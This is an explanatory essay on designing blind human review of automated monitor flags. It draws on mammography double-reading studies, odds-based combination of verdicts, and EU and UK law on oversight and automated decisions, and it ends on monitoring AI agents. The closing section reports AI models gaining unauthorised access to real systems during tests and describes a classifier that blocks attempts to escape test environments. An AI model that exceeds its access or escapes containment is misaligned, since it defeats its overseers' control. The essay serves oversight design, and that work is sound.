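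Experts also miss more cases when those cases are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Radiologists missed 30 percent of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in a single session, where half showed cancer, they missed 12 percent. They knew this session was a test and may have tried harder, so rarity might not explain the whole difference.

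The main cause seems to be that people demand stronger evidence when targets are rare (c rises), while their ability to tell targets from other cases (d′) stays about the same. This fits an experiment by Gur, Rockette and colleagues (2003), who varied the share of abnormal chest images between 2 and 28 percent and found no significant effect on how well readers could tell abnormal images from normal ones.

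In the tool-search experiment, each time the share of targets halved, the miss rate rose by roughly four percentage points. If reviewers of flagged cases behaved similarly, adding 1,000 controls to the queue would make them miss about four more of the 100 bad cases that the monitor had caught, while the controls would contain only one bad case on average. Judging claims or transcripts is different from spotting a hammer in a picture, so the real effect could be much smaller or larger. Controls are useful because they make verdicts more independent and give a better measure of the monitor, but an organisation should not expect them to increase the number of bad cases it catches.

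An organisation can counter the effect by planting cases it already knows are bad. Airports do this with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. In the queue of 2,000, about 110 planted cases would bring the share of bad ones back to 10 percent and add only about 5 percent to the work. The organisation could also use them to measure how many bad cases each reviewer misses, which it needs to know to interpret the verdicts on its controls. However, reviewers who find bad cases more often will probably need less evidence to uphold the next one, so they will also wrongly uphold more harmless cases.

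## Combining a blind verdict with the model's score

A flag and a blind verdict are separate pieces of evidence about the same case, so an organisation that acts on the verdict alone ignores the evidence from the flag. A short formula can combine the two, but it is accurate only if the reviewer did not know about the flag and does not tend to make the same mistakes as the monitor.

### The odds rule

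The formula uses odds, which are the probability that a case is bad divided by the probability that it is not. If one case in 1,000 is bad, the odds are 1 to 999. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable that evidence is when a case is bad than when it is harmless:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of the flag × likelihood ratio of the verdict

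Suppose the monitor flags 50 percent of bad cases and 0.5 percent of harmless ones, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 100. A reviewer working blind gives a verdict of "bad" to 80 percent of bad cases and 5 percent of harmless ones. That verdict has a likelihood ratio of 16 (80 ÷ 5), and a verdict of "clean" has a ratio of 0.21 (20 ÷ 95).

| Evidence so far | Odds | Probability that the case is bad |
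|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| Flag | 0.10 | 9% |
| Flag and a verdict of "bad" | 1.60 | 62% |
| Flag and a verdict of "clean" | 0.021 | 2% |

A flagged case that the reviewer clears is still about 20 times as likely to be bad as an average case. Breast screening has a similar pattern. *Review of the evidence on the use of arbitration or consensus* (Hackney, Szczepura and colleagues, 2017) reports that cancers appeared between screenings substantially more often after the two readers disagreed than after both found nothing. The combined probability is therefore worth keeping on file in case new evidence turns up.

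The formula can also use the score itself. A calibrated score already combines the prior odds with the model's evidence, so only the verdict is missing:

posterior odds = score ÷ (1 − score) × likelihood ratio of the verdict

*Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (2021) calibrates the model's scores, then combines them with a person's answer, using a record of how often the person gives each answer when each possible answer is true.

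The same verdict can lead to different actions depending on the model's score. A "clean" verdict lowers the probability from 5 percent to about 1 percent if the score was 0.05, but only from 50 percent to 17 percent if it was 0.5. If a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms, acting is worthwhile whenever the probability exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5 percent. A "clean" verdict is then enough to close the case only if the score was below about 0.19. Above that, the organisation should get another opinion.

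Likelihood ratios can go out of date. If a monitor starts to flag twice as many harmless cases without catching more bad ones, its likelihood ratio halves. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes a live test at two London screening services in 2023 that used a threshold based on 2016 data. At first the AI flagged 11.3 percent of women at one service and 12.3 percent at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8 and 5.3 percent.

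The formula also won't always improve decisions much. In the fact-checking experiment, people lost almost no accuracy by underusing the AI's information.

### Counting the flag twice

The formula gives the wrong answer if the reviewer has already taken the flag into account. Suppose a reviewer sees the flag, reads the file and correctly concludes that the case is 62 percent likely to be bad. If the software multiplies the odds by 100 again, they rise from 1.6 to 160, which is a probability of over 99 percent. A benefits office might then stop the claimant's payments instead of asking for more documents.

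A reviewer who copies the flag causes a different error. Their verdict adds no information, so the probability is still 9 percent, but the software multiplies the odds by 16 and reports 62 percent. Most reviewers who see a flag probably fall between these extremes. Nobody knows how much weight each reviewer gave the flag, so the software can't correct for its influence afterwards. With sequential reveal, the software should use the first verdict in the formula, not the revised one.

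Even with the flag hidden, the monitor's evidence can be counted twice if reviewers give a probability instead of a verdict. In the half-and-half queue described earlier, reviewers know that about one case in 20 is bad. That share is high because half the queue is flagged cases, so it already reflects the monitor's work. If a reviewer gives a case a 30 percent chance of being bad, the software should divide the odds for that estimate (0.43) by the starting odds (0.053). The result, about 8, is the likelihood ratio of what the reviewer found in the file.

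People can make the same mistake in their heads when they see a model's output. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who treats their own evidence and the AI's as independent when the two overlap. The person's expected loss is

1/T + 2λτ ÷ T²

where τ is the precision of the AI's evidence, T is the combined precision of the AI's evidence, the person's evidence and what they knew beforehand, and λ is the overlap. If all three sources have a precision of 1, the loss is 0.33 with no overlap and 0.56 with complete overlap. Without the AI it would be 0.50, so the AI's advice makes this person less accurate once the overlap exceeds 0.75.

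### When the reviewer and the model share blind spots

Blinding prevents copying, but the reviewer and the monitor still examine the same case and may make the same mistake. A large gift from a relative could look like undeclared income to both. The formula assumes that their errors are independent given the truth, which means that among harmless cases, and among bad ones, the reviewer is no more likely to be wrong when the monitor is wrong.

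Suppose the reviewer wrongly judges 5 percent of all harmless cases to be bad, but 20 percent of the harmless cases that the monitor flags. A verdict of "bad" on a flagged case then has a likelihood ratio of 4 instead of 16, and the true probability that the case is bad is 29 percent instead of 62 percent.

Overlap can be much greater than this, even between people who work separately. Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, counted the decisions of pairs of mammogram readers in England who reported not having seen each other's opinions. The table covers 315,395 women who had attended screening before. The last column shows what the odds rule would predict from each reader's overall error rates.

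| Who recommended recall | Women | Had cancer | Predicted if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both readers | 7,488 | 34% | 85% |
| First reader only | 4,820 | 4.4% | 13% |
| Second reader only | 3,900 | 8.7% | 15% |
| Neither | 299,187 | 0.8% | 0.5% |

A second reader's recommendation to recall had a likelihood ratio of about 19 on its own, but only 1.8 after the first reader had also recommended recall. Both readers recommended recall for 4,924 women without cancer, about 19 times as many as independent errors would produce, evidently because some healthy tissue looks suspicious to almost everyone. Both readers also often missed the same cancers, but many of these misses were unavoidable because the count includes cancers found up to the next screening, three years later.

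An organisation can avoid assuming independence by measuring the reviewer's error rates on flagged cases alone:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of the flag × likelihood ratio of the verdict among flagged cases

This version is correct however much the errors overlap. It requires blind verdicts on flagged cases whose true answers are known from follow-up or an expert panel. With 100 flagged cases that are actually bad, an estimated sensitivity of 80 percent has a margin of error of about 8 points. Unflagged cases need their own rates, which the organisation can estimate from controls and planted cases.

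*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) summarises overlap in one number:

excess joint error = share of cases both get wrong − (reviewer's error rate × model's error rate)

Suppose the reviewer and the model are each wrong in 10 percent of cases. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong in 1 percent of cases, and the reviewer could correct the model in 9 percent. If both are wrong in 6 percent of cases, that is 5 points more than unrelated errors would produce, and the reviewer could correct the model in only 4 percent. When bad cases are rare, this excess should be calculated separately for bad and harmless cases, because errors on harmless cases would otherwise outweigh errors on bad ones.

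These measurements also need blind verdicts. Otherwise the organisation couldn't tell whether people and the model found the same cases hard or whether people had copied the model.

Overall agreement is no more useful here than it was for checking the AI judge. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, doesn't solve the problem. Quinn and colleagues found that kappa was almost the same for first and later screenings (61.6 and 61.8 on a scale where 100 is perfect), even though readers disagreed more than twice as often at first screenings. A simpler check is to count the cancers that only one reader caught. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Single Reader Hit and Miss Rates in the Breast Screening Service* suggests doing this with 12 months of data.

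A model may share fewer of a person's errors than a second person would. When Kelly and colleagues replaced the second human reader with an AI system, the new pair found 231 cancers that the two people had missed, but missed 40 that the two people had found. The less the errors overlap, the more a second opinion can add. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, show that if the person's and the model's errors are negatively correlated, so that each tends to be right where the other is wrong, a decision-maker can find strategies that guarantee an improvement.

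### Double reading of mammograms

Breast screening is the closest human precedent, because two people judge the same images and programmes differ on whether the second reader sees the first one's decision. Yee's *Does double reading improve breast cancer screening?* reports that 12 of 33 English centres hid the first decision from the second reader. The NHS still leaves the choice to each centre.

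Cooper and colleagues used a larger set of 43 centres from the same trial. Blinded second readers agreed with a recommendation to recall less often than those who could see the first reader's opinion, by 5.6 percentage points over all screenings. When the first reader had found nothing suspicious, blinding made almost no difference. Seeing the first reader's opinion therefore seems to have made second readers more likely to recall women, but not more likely to dismiss them.

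In England, when the first two readers disagree, a third reader or a panel makes the decision, which is called arbitration. If the second reader copies the first reader's recommendation to recall a woman, there is no disagreement, and at many centres she goes straight to further tests. When second readers were not blinded, first readers wanted to recall 39,407 women. If blinding explains the whole difference in disagreement, up to about 2,200 of these women bypassed arbitration because the second reader copied the first.

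The slightly higher PPV with blinding fits this explanation. Sensitivity was nearly the same (82.4 and 82.6 percent), so the improvement came from about two fewer false recalls per 1,000 women. But the centres chose whether to blind, and those that did may have had more experienced readers or different patients. Where second readers were blinded, they recommended recall for 0.45 percentage points fewer women, but first readers also recommended it for 0.26 points fewer, so differences between centres could explain more than half of the apparent effect on recalls. Six centres used both methods and had similar results, which is somewhat better evidence, but they didn't assign the method at random either.

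A Dutch programme made a fairer comparison by switching between blinded and non-blinded reading every month. *Comparison of the diagnostic workup of women referred* (Weber, Klompenhouwer and colleagues) reports 44,491 blinded and 42,996 non-blinded screenings. Blinding raised the programme's sensitivity from 76 to 83 percent and the share of women recalled unnecessarily from 2.2 to 2.6 percent. Detection rose from 6.5 to 7.4 cancers per 1,000 women, though that difference alone could be due to chance. About one in five of the additional recalls found a cancer, roughly the same as for recalls in general.

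Blinding increased recalls in the Netherlands but seemed to reduce them in England, probably because the two programmes handle disagreements differently. The Dutch programme recalled every woman whom either reader wanted to recall, so more disagreement led to more recalls, while in England it led to more arbitration. The Dutch researchers asked a third radiologist to settle their disputed cases retrospectively.

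| Reading | Who was recalled | Recall rate | PPV | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded | Anyone either reader chose | 3.4% | 22.3% | 83.2% |
| Blinded | Third reader settled disputes | 2.2% | 31.2% | 76.0% |
| Not blinded | Anyone either reader chose | 2.8% | 23.2% | 76.0% |
| Not blinded | Third reader settled disputes | 2.3% | 27.5% | 72.7% |

Blinded reading with a third reader to arbitrate had the same sensitivity as non-blinded reading without one, but recalled about a fifth fewer women. However, arbitration removed most of the sensitivity that blinding had added. The third reader's decisions did not affect real patients, so an arbitrator in clinical practice might have been more cautious.

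### Settling disagreements

A fixed rule takes the least work to settle a disagreement. Examples are the odds formula and the Dutch rule of recalling anyone whom either reader chose. Arbitration takes more work but can remove many false alarms. In *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018), which covers 805,206 women in England, the either-reader rule would have recalled 6.2 percent of women. Arbitration reduced this to 4.1 percent, below the first reader's rate of 4.8 percent.

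As with the AI judge, arbitrating only disagreements leaves shared errors in place. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) examines rules of this kind, under which the final answer must match the two verdicts whenever they agree. The NHS Breast Screening Programme therefore notes in its guidance that arbitrators can reduce unnecessary recalls but cannot raise sensitivity.

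English readers disagreed about only 3 or 4 percent of women, but a monitor and its reviewer will disagree far more often. In the example at the start of this section, 91 of the 1,000 flagged cases are bad, and the reviewer dismisses 882 cases, including 18 bad ones. The table compares three ways to handle those 882 disagreements, assuming that errors are independent and that a discussion takes as much staff time as five ordinary reviews, the figure Kelly and colleagues assume for arbitration.

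| Method | Extra work | Effect on errors |
|---|---|---|
| Formula using only the flag and verdict | None | The 18 bad cases stay dismissed |
| Blind third judgement | 882 reviews | Catches 15 of the 18 and adds 43 false alarms |
| Open discussion | Equivalent to about 4,400 reviews | Depends on the group |

It is better to apply the formula to the scores first and send another person only the dismissed cases that still look risky, such as those scoring above 0.19. Sending every disagreement would nearly double the work.

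A blind third judgement keeps the evidence independent, but the estimate that it would catch 15 of the 18 is optimistic, because two people often make the same mistakes. The third reviewer must also be unable to tell that a case is disputed, so the queue should include some cases on which the monitor and the first reviewer agreed. Those cases would also help uncover shared errors. Breast screening offers little evidence on this method, because arbitrators usually see the earlier opinions. In the Scottish service that de Vries and colleagues studied, arbitrators saw both readers' opinions. Pairs of readers with a kappa of 0.4 sent them 36 more cases per 1,000 than pairs with a kappa of 0.8, so blinding is likely to increase arbitrators' work if it lowers agreement.

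Open discussion lets people explain what they saw and correct a simple oversight, but a senior or forceful member can dominate it. Hackney and colleagues found no evidence that panels miss fewer cancers than a single arbitrator. They describe one experiment that combined separate readings by voting rules, without discussion. Larger groups caught more cancers and raised fewer false alarms, but the readings were a test that did not affect patients, and each additional vote requires another reading.

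Readers who discuss a case can also discard much of what a model contributes. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) used past mammograms from 45,602 women to compare reading by two humans with reading by one human and an AI. Pairs of readers settled the disputed cases together and could see which opinion was the AI's. One of the two centres also sent these pairs every case that both initial readers wanted to recall.

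| | Two people | One person and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cases sent to arbitration | 3,449 | 5,283 |
| Cancers between screenings, flagged before arbitration | 15.4% | 32.4% |
| Cancers between screenings, recalled after arbitration | 5.9% | 8.8% |
| Healthy women recalled after arbitration | 3.5% | 3.2% |

The pairs correctly overruled the AI on 2,307 healthy women, but also overruled it on 93 women who did have cancer or whose cancer appeared later. Like the Stockholm panels, they may have trusted the AI too little, but they often had good reason to overrule it, since in 36 of the 84 cancer cases with a known location, the AI had marked only the wrong place. After arbitration, the AI had little effect on overall detection (7.8 cancers per 1,000 women, against 7.6 with two human readers). Kelly and colleagues had found that the same AI system increased detection by 18 to 20 percent before arbitration.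 An organisation that estimates a monitor's benefit from its flags alone could therefore greatly overestimate how many more bad cases it will act on.

Reviewers can settle a disagreement quickly when they have evidence that the model lacks. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, senior readers checked 1,345 additional cases that an AI had flagged. They recalled 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer. About 90 percent of the checks took no longer than an ordinary reading, and readers dismissed more than half of the cases after looking at earlier mammograms, which the AI had not used. With a stricter threshold, they would have checked only 896 cases and still found 10 of the 11 cancers.

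## What reviewers and the people under review must be told

An organisation that hides scores to keep verdicts independent withholds information that people such as reviewers, those they judge and outside auditors may have a right, or even a duty, to see. It can meet most of their claims without unblinding anyone too early by giving the information to someone else or waiting until later to share it.

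### Can a blind reviewer oversee an AI system?

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, lists what the people assigned to oversight must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The table compares a reviewer who never sees the model's output with a supervisor who does.

| Ability | Blind reviewer | Supervisor with access |
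|---|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults | Can learn about it in training, but can't notice a fault in scores they never see | Yes |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Only in general terms | Yes |
| Interpret the output correctly | No | Yes |
| Disregard or override the output | Can reject a flag, but without knowing it | Yes |
| Stop the system | Would have little reason to | Yes |

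A reviewer who doesn't know that a model was involved can't do all this. Even a reviewer who knows this only in general terms would miss most faults. For example, if the monitor suddenly began to flag twice as many harmless claims, the reviewer would notice only a longer queue.

But judging one case is a different job from overseeing the system. Article 14 concerns the people assigned to oversight and doesn't require everyone who handles a case to be one of them. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but is otherwise free to organise its staff. It could therefore have many blind reviewers and a few overseers who see every score, verdict and later outcome. This seems a fair reading, but courts have not had a chance to confirm it because these rules do not apply yet.

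The organisation must also follow the supplier's instructions, which may include oversight measures. If the instructions require the user to check each score against the file, hiding the score could breach them. A buyer who wants blind review should settle this before signing the contract.

For some systems that identify people from their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The article doesn't specify whether the second person may know the first one's answer, but the breast screening studies described earlier suggest that hiding it is better.

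The duties on high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending regulation adopted that May postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The amended *Article 113* on artificialintelligenceact.eu postpones the sections on high-risk systems together, so the delay covers both oversight and the duties of organisations that use them.

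### What reviewers should know and agree to

Before using a high-risk system at work, an employer will have to tell the affected workers and their representatives that they will be "subject to" it. It is debatable whether this duty covers a reviewer whose queue is filled by a monitor. The argument that it does is stronger if the employer also uses the system to assess staff, for example by planting known bad cases and recording who misses them.

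It is better to tell reviewers in any case. The fingerprint examiners described earlier did not know that their casework included an experiment. That is easier to defend for a single study than for a permanent arrangement, which staff would probably discover, and they might then suspect every odd case of being a test. A general notice avoids this without revealing anything about a particular case:

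> A model selected some of the cases in your queue, and others were chosen at random or have known answers. We will not tell you which are which before you give your verdict. We record the model's scores. We will not hold you responsible for information we withheld from you.

The notice is safe only if the queue contains enough control cases.

Reviewers have to agree to the method in advance, since asking them about each case would reveal the flag. But an employee whose job depends on saying yes isn't completely free to refuse, so signed consent shouldn't be the only safeguard. Staff representatives could help decide how many planted cases to use and whether the results may affect anyone's pay. Reviewers also need a way to report that a file lacks information they need, so that blinding doesn't force them to guess.

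### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine on Uber to Article 22.

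An organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee automatically approve the machine's recommendations. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a guide from LOTI, London's local-government technology office, explains that under European guidelines human intervention has to be meaningful and not "just a token gesture".

The EU's highest court (CJEU) went further in *OQ v Land Hessen* (December 2023). A woman identified as OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and broadly how it calculated scores, but said the details were a trade secret. It also argued that it had decided nothing, because its business partners chose whom to lend to.

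The court rejected that argument. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency would owe people no explanation because it had made no decision, and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

The ruling depends on how lenders used the score. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders almost always refused applicants with a low score, and Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, points out that the score counted as a decision because of this finding. The reasoning could still apply well beyond credit. DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports that, on the day of the ruling, the city's data protection commissioner discussed it in relation to AI systems that prepare decisions for others, as credit agencies do.

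#### Why blinding may help

A reviewer cannot draw strongly on a score they never see. If they judge the raw file and their verdict settles the case, the institution has a good argument that a person made the decision. In the earlier example, blind reviewers upheld only 15 percent of flags, whereas refusals in the SCHUFA case were nearly automatic.

A high uphold rate doesn't prove that reviewers defer to the flag, though. If 95 percent of a monitor's flags were correct, careful reviewers working blind would uphold nearly all of them. The random test described earlier provides better evidence. If reviewers uphold 90 percent of flagged cases without seeing the flag and 91 percent when they see it, the flag hardly affects their verdicts. If the figures are 50 and 90 percent, the flag clearly affects them, and an institution that shows it would have trouble denying that its staff rely heavily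 on it.

This protection is lost if software makes the final decision. Suppose a reviewer clears a claim that scored 0.5. By the formula in the previous section, the risk is still 17 percent, which may be above the threshold for action. If the software then refuses the claim automatically, the reviewer's verdict was only one input to an automated decision. Sending the claim to another person who is free to approve it avoids this problem.

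#### Why selection may still matter

Hiding the score leaves the choice of whom to review entirely to the model. That choice could itself be a decision under Article 22 if it affects people seriously enough. The court interpreted "decision" broadly and warned against treating a score as merely a preparatory step. The effects of being flagged can range from a few extra minutes of an employee's time to a home visit or a suspended payment.

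It can be hard to judge whether a flag's effect on someone is minor, as with the British benefits department's model. Its flags typically delay an honest claimant's advance by only a day, but advances are for people who can't wait for their first regular payment, and a day may matter a great deal to some of them.

An institution that suspends payments as soon as a flag appears is in a weaker legal position, because the claimant loses money before a person looks at the file. Continuing payments until the reviewer decides would reduce the legal risk, but some of the money would go to fraudsters. The institution could instead seek legal authority for automated selection. According to the GDPR's recitals, national law may authorise fraud and tax-evasion monitoring, but only with safeguards.

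### The British test

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has rewritten Article 22. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* says the new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* reports that the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes the change as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards".

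*Chapter III Rights of the data subject*, as amended, defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using personal data to predict things such as someone's reliability or behaviour. Blind review should count in the institution's favour, since the reviewer doesn't see the profile. If a decision is solely automated, the institution must let the person under review make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

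The law doesn't define meaningful involvement any further, although *Chapter III Rights of the data subject* lets ministers specify by regulation what does or doesn't qualify, so they could rule blind review in or out. *What does the ICO’s warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, a legal commentary from Chambers, says a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. A blind reviewer meets both conditions if no manager or software can mechanically overturn the verdict.

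The ICO's draft guidance, *What is ADM?* (2026), suggests that selection can count as a decision. It gives the example of a hospital that uses predicted risk to sort incoming patients by urgency. The guidance treats this as automated decision-making if there is no meaningful human involvement in the sorting, even though doctors will presumably examine the patients later. Benefit claims are seldom as urgent as medical emergencies, so the same conclusion doesn't automatically follow for a fraud queue. But the guidance also warns that an organisation which misidentifies the real decision can easily look for human involvement at the wrong point. For example, if a suspension harmed a claimant, a thorough blind review of the claim a week later doesn't help.

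All this could change, because the draft dates from March 2026 and *AdTech 3.0* (ICO, 2026) still listed the ICO's guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming in mid-November. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

### The case for putting the score in the file

Robin Frank, a Pittsburgh lawyer for parents who may lose their children, argues in the Associated Press' *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (2022) that families should have everything in their file, including Allegheny County's risk score. Some clients have asked whether the system was watching them because they had used public services, and Frank couldn't tell them.

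The best reason for access to the score is that it may have been wrong. The software fault described earlier lasted more than two years. An erroneously high score might have led to a family being investigated, and their lawyer could not have discovered the error without seeing the score. Hiding the score from the investigator would not have protected the family, because the error would have occurred before the investigator became involved.

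The county has given several reasons for keeping scores sealed. When a judge demanded a family's score, the county resisted because it did not want to influence the proceedings. Erin Dalton, the director of its human services department, feared that parents who learned their scores might avoid services they needed. The manager of the call screeners was torn about disclosing scores, partly because the tool is so complex.

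The concern about the judge is the most convincing. The score predicts whether a court will remove a child, so it isn't evidence of what a parent did, and a judge who relied on it would be following a prediction of their own decision. The fear that disclosure would discourage families from seeking help is also reasonable, but secrecy could discourage them just as much if they suspect that every clinic visit counts against them. The score's complexity is a reason to explain it properly rather than withhold it.

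In 2022, Larimer County in Colorado was testing a similar tool and planned to share scores with families if it adopted the tool. Douglas County said it would share them on request. Oregon did not share the scores from its tool. The report gives no evidence on whether sharing scores changed families' behavior or courts' decisions.

Delaying disclosure would meet most of Frank's objection. The county could give the score to a family's lawyer once the investigator has recorded their findings. The lawyer could then challenge the decision to investigate, and an official who is not involved in the court case would hear the challenge. The judge would not need to see the score unless one side showed that it had affected the evidence.

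#### What people can already demand

When Article 22 applies, people in the EU can ask for meaningful information about the logic behind a decision. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) describes a case in which an Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the information must let the customer understand which of their data the system used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result might be.

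If blind review makes the human decision independent enough to fall outside Article 22, it may also remove the person's right to this explanation. An institution would then owe people less information about its model because it had been more careful with its reviewers. The AI Act will partly close this gap from December 2027, when organisations that use an Annex III system to make decisions about people, or to assist in making them, must tell those people so. Choosing which claims an employee will examine probably counts as assistance, but the text doesn't say so.

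British benefit claimants are also entitled to written reasons for any decision they can appeal, according to *Counsel*, a magazine for barristers. It adds that failing to make clear whether a decision was automated could itself be grounds for a legal challenge. A caseworker who hasn't seen the AI score can give honest and complete reasons for refusing a claim, because the score played no part in the decision. But they can't explain why the department picked the claim for review, so someone with access to the records has to do that.

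### Hiding a score from a caseworker and a system from the public

*Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, says that the benefits department profiled about a million people in a year with its advances model and went to court to keep details of the model's data risks secret. It also says that the department withheld or heavily redacted other documents, and treated even the programming languages it used as too sensitive to publish. The group wants the department to stop using any tool with unexplained bias.

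None of these complaints is about hiding scores from caseworkers. If caseworkers saw the scores, claimants would still not know what data the model uses or why it flags some groups more often. Publishing the model's error rates would not give a caseworker any information about the claim on the screen. An institution that cites the benefits of blind review to defend public secrecy is confusing two separate policies.

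Secrecy towards the public needs its own justification. The department's reason is preventing fraud, which is a better argument for hiding a model's inputs than for hiding its error rates. For example, telling refused applicants which change would have lowered their score helps honest people correct mistakes, but it also helps fraudsters prepare their next application.

Under the Austrian ruling, an organisation that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the competing interests. National law may not automatically exclude access whenever a trade secret is at stake. An institution could handle disputes over fraud controls similarly, so that the body that wants to keep the secret doesn't have the final say.

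### Access for auditors

Auditors don't decide individual cases, so they can see the scores without biasing a verdict. They need the scores to check for errors and discrimination that neither a blind reviewer nor a claimant could detect. But an auditor who re-judges cases to measure accuracy should give a verdict before seeing the score.

The inquiry into the benefits department's model described earlier shows that outsiders can inspect a secret system. IMA staff met officials and visited the department, but they could publish almost nothing about what they saw, so the public has to trust their judgement. An inspection would be more convincing if the auditor could publish its method and main error rates, even if the inputs stayed secret.

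Auditors also depend on old records. The AI Act will require organisations to keep the automatic logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Six months is often too short to find out whether a score was right. Allegheny's model predicts events over two years, and some missed cancers appear only at the next screening, which in England is three years later. But the GDPR forbids keeping identifiable data for longer than necessary. A sensible compromise is to keep each score until its outcome is known and the time for appeals has passed, then remove the personal details and keep the rest for statistics.

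### Liability for a finding that nobody saw

Suppose a model marks a tumour, the hospital hides the mark, and the radiologist calls the scan normal. A year later the patient has advanced cancer and sues. The radiologist can reply that they never saw the mark, but the hospital had the information and chose not to use it.

*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein and colleagues, 2025) tested how the public might judge a similar case. American adults acting as mock jurors read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a cancer. They were more likely to side with the patient when an AI system had found the abnormality than when the AI had also missed it. Telling them the AI's error rates could make them more lenient towards the radiologist.

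The experiment used short written scenarios, whereas real juries hear witnesses and deliberate. It also doesn't show whom jurors would blame if the radiologist had never seen the AI's finding. They might excuse the radiologist and blame the hospital more. Either way, a correct AI finding in the records is likely to help the patient's lawyer.

Deleting hidden findings once the radiologist has cleared a scan would be a bad idea even if the hospital had no duty to keep logs. The records would often help the hospital defend itself over a missed tumour by showing that the AI had missed it too, and a court may assume the worst about a hospital that erased them. Deletion also prevents the hospital from finding out which cancers its radiologists miss.

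Complete records also put a single error in context. In the previous section's example, a reviewer dismissed 882 flagged cases, of which 864 were harmless. A jury that hears about only one of the 18 wrong dismissals will think the flag was an obvious warning. The hospital can use its log to show that 98 percent of such dismissals were right.

Still, the patient's lawyer could ask why nobody took a second look, and the hospital can't answer that with good statistics. An alert like the German screening programme's safety net would prompt the radiologist to look again. A hospital that wants to keep the score hidden can instead have another blind reader check any scan that the AI rated highly suspicious but the radiologist called normal. Either method is better for patients than leaving a correct finding in a sealed log, and should also be easier to defend in court.

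### Rules for unsealing

Before the first dispute, an organisation should decide who can open a score, since any rule made afterwards will look self-serving. For each case, the log should record the score, the threshold, the model version, whether the case was a control, the reviewer's first and final verdicts, and everyone who opened the score and when. Frank recalls hearing a social worker discuss a mother's score in court around 2018, while county officials said they could not imagine how that could have happened. A record of who had opened the score might have settled the matter.

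| Time or event | Who can open the score | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first verdict | Overseers | They don't discuss individual cases with reviewers |
| Immediate danger to someone | The overseer on duty, who can pass it on | The overseer records the reason |
| After the first verdict | The reviewer, if the organisation uses sequential reveal | The software has locked the verdict |
| After the final decision | The person judged or their lawyer, on request | If the organisation objects, a regulator or court decides |
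| During an appeal | The appeal body | It first forms a provisional view of the case, unless the appeal is about the score itself |
| At any time | Auditors and regulators | They don't pass scores to reviewers |

The emergency exception needs a narrow definition, such as a credible threat to a child's life. If overseers can release any score that worries them, reviewers will soon learn that a message from an overseer means a high score. An auditor can count in the log how often overseers use the exception and check whether those cases were urgent.

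## Setting up human review for a monitor of AI agents

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks on its own, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. The company that runs it keeps a transcript of its instructions, its reasoning, and every action and result. A monitor, usually another model, scans these transcripts and sends suspicious ones to staff. According to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), such monitors are now the main way developers oversee the agents they run internally, and developers often build them from their own internal models. If reviewers accept the monitor's output without checking it, the company's models are in effect checking each other.

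### What Anthropic has published about its reviews

Anthropic published several accounts of its monitoring in 2026, after its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that checks in real time for attempts to escape a test environment. When it detects one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also runs monitors over transcripts after agents have finished.

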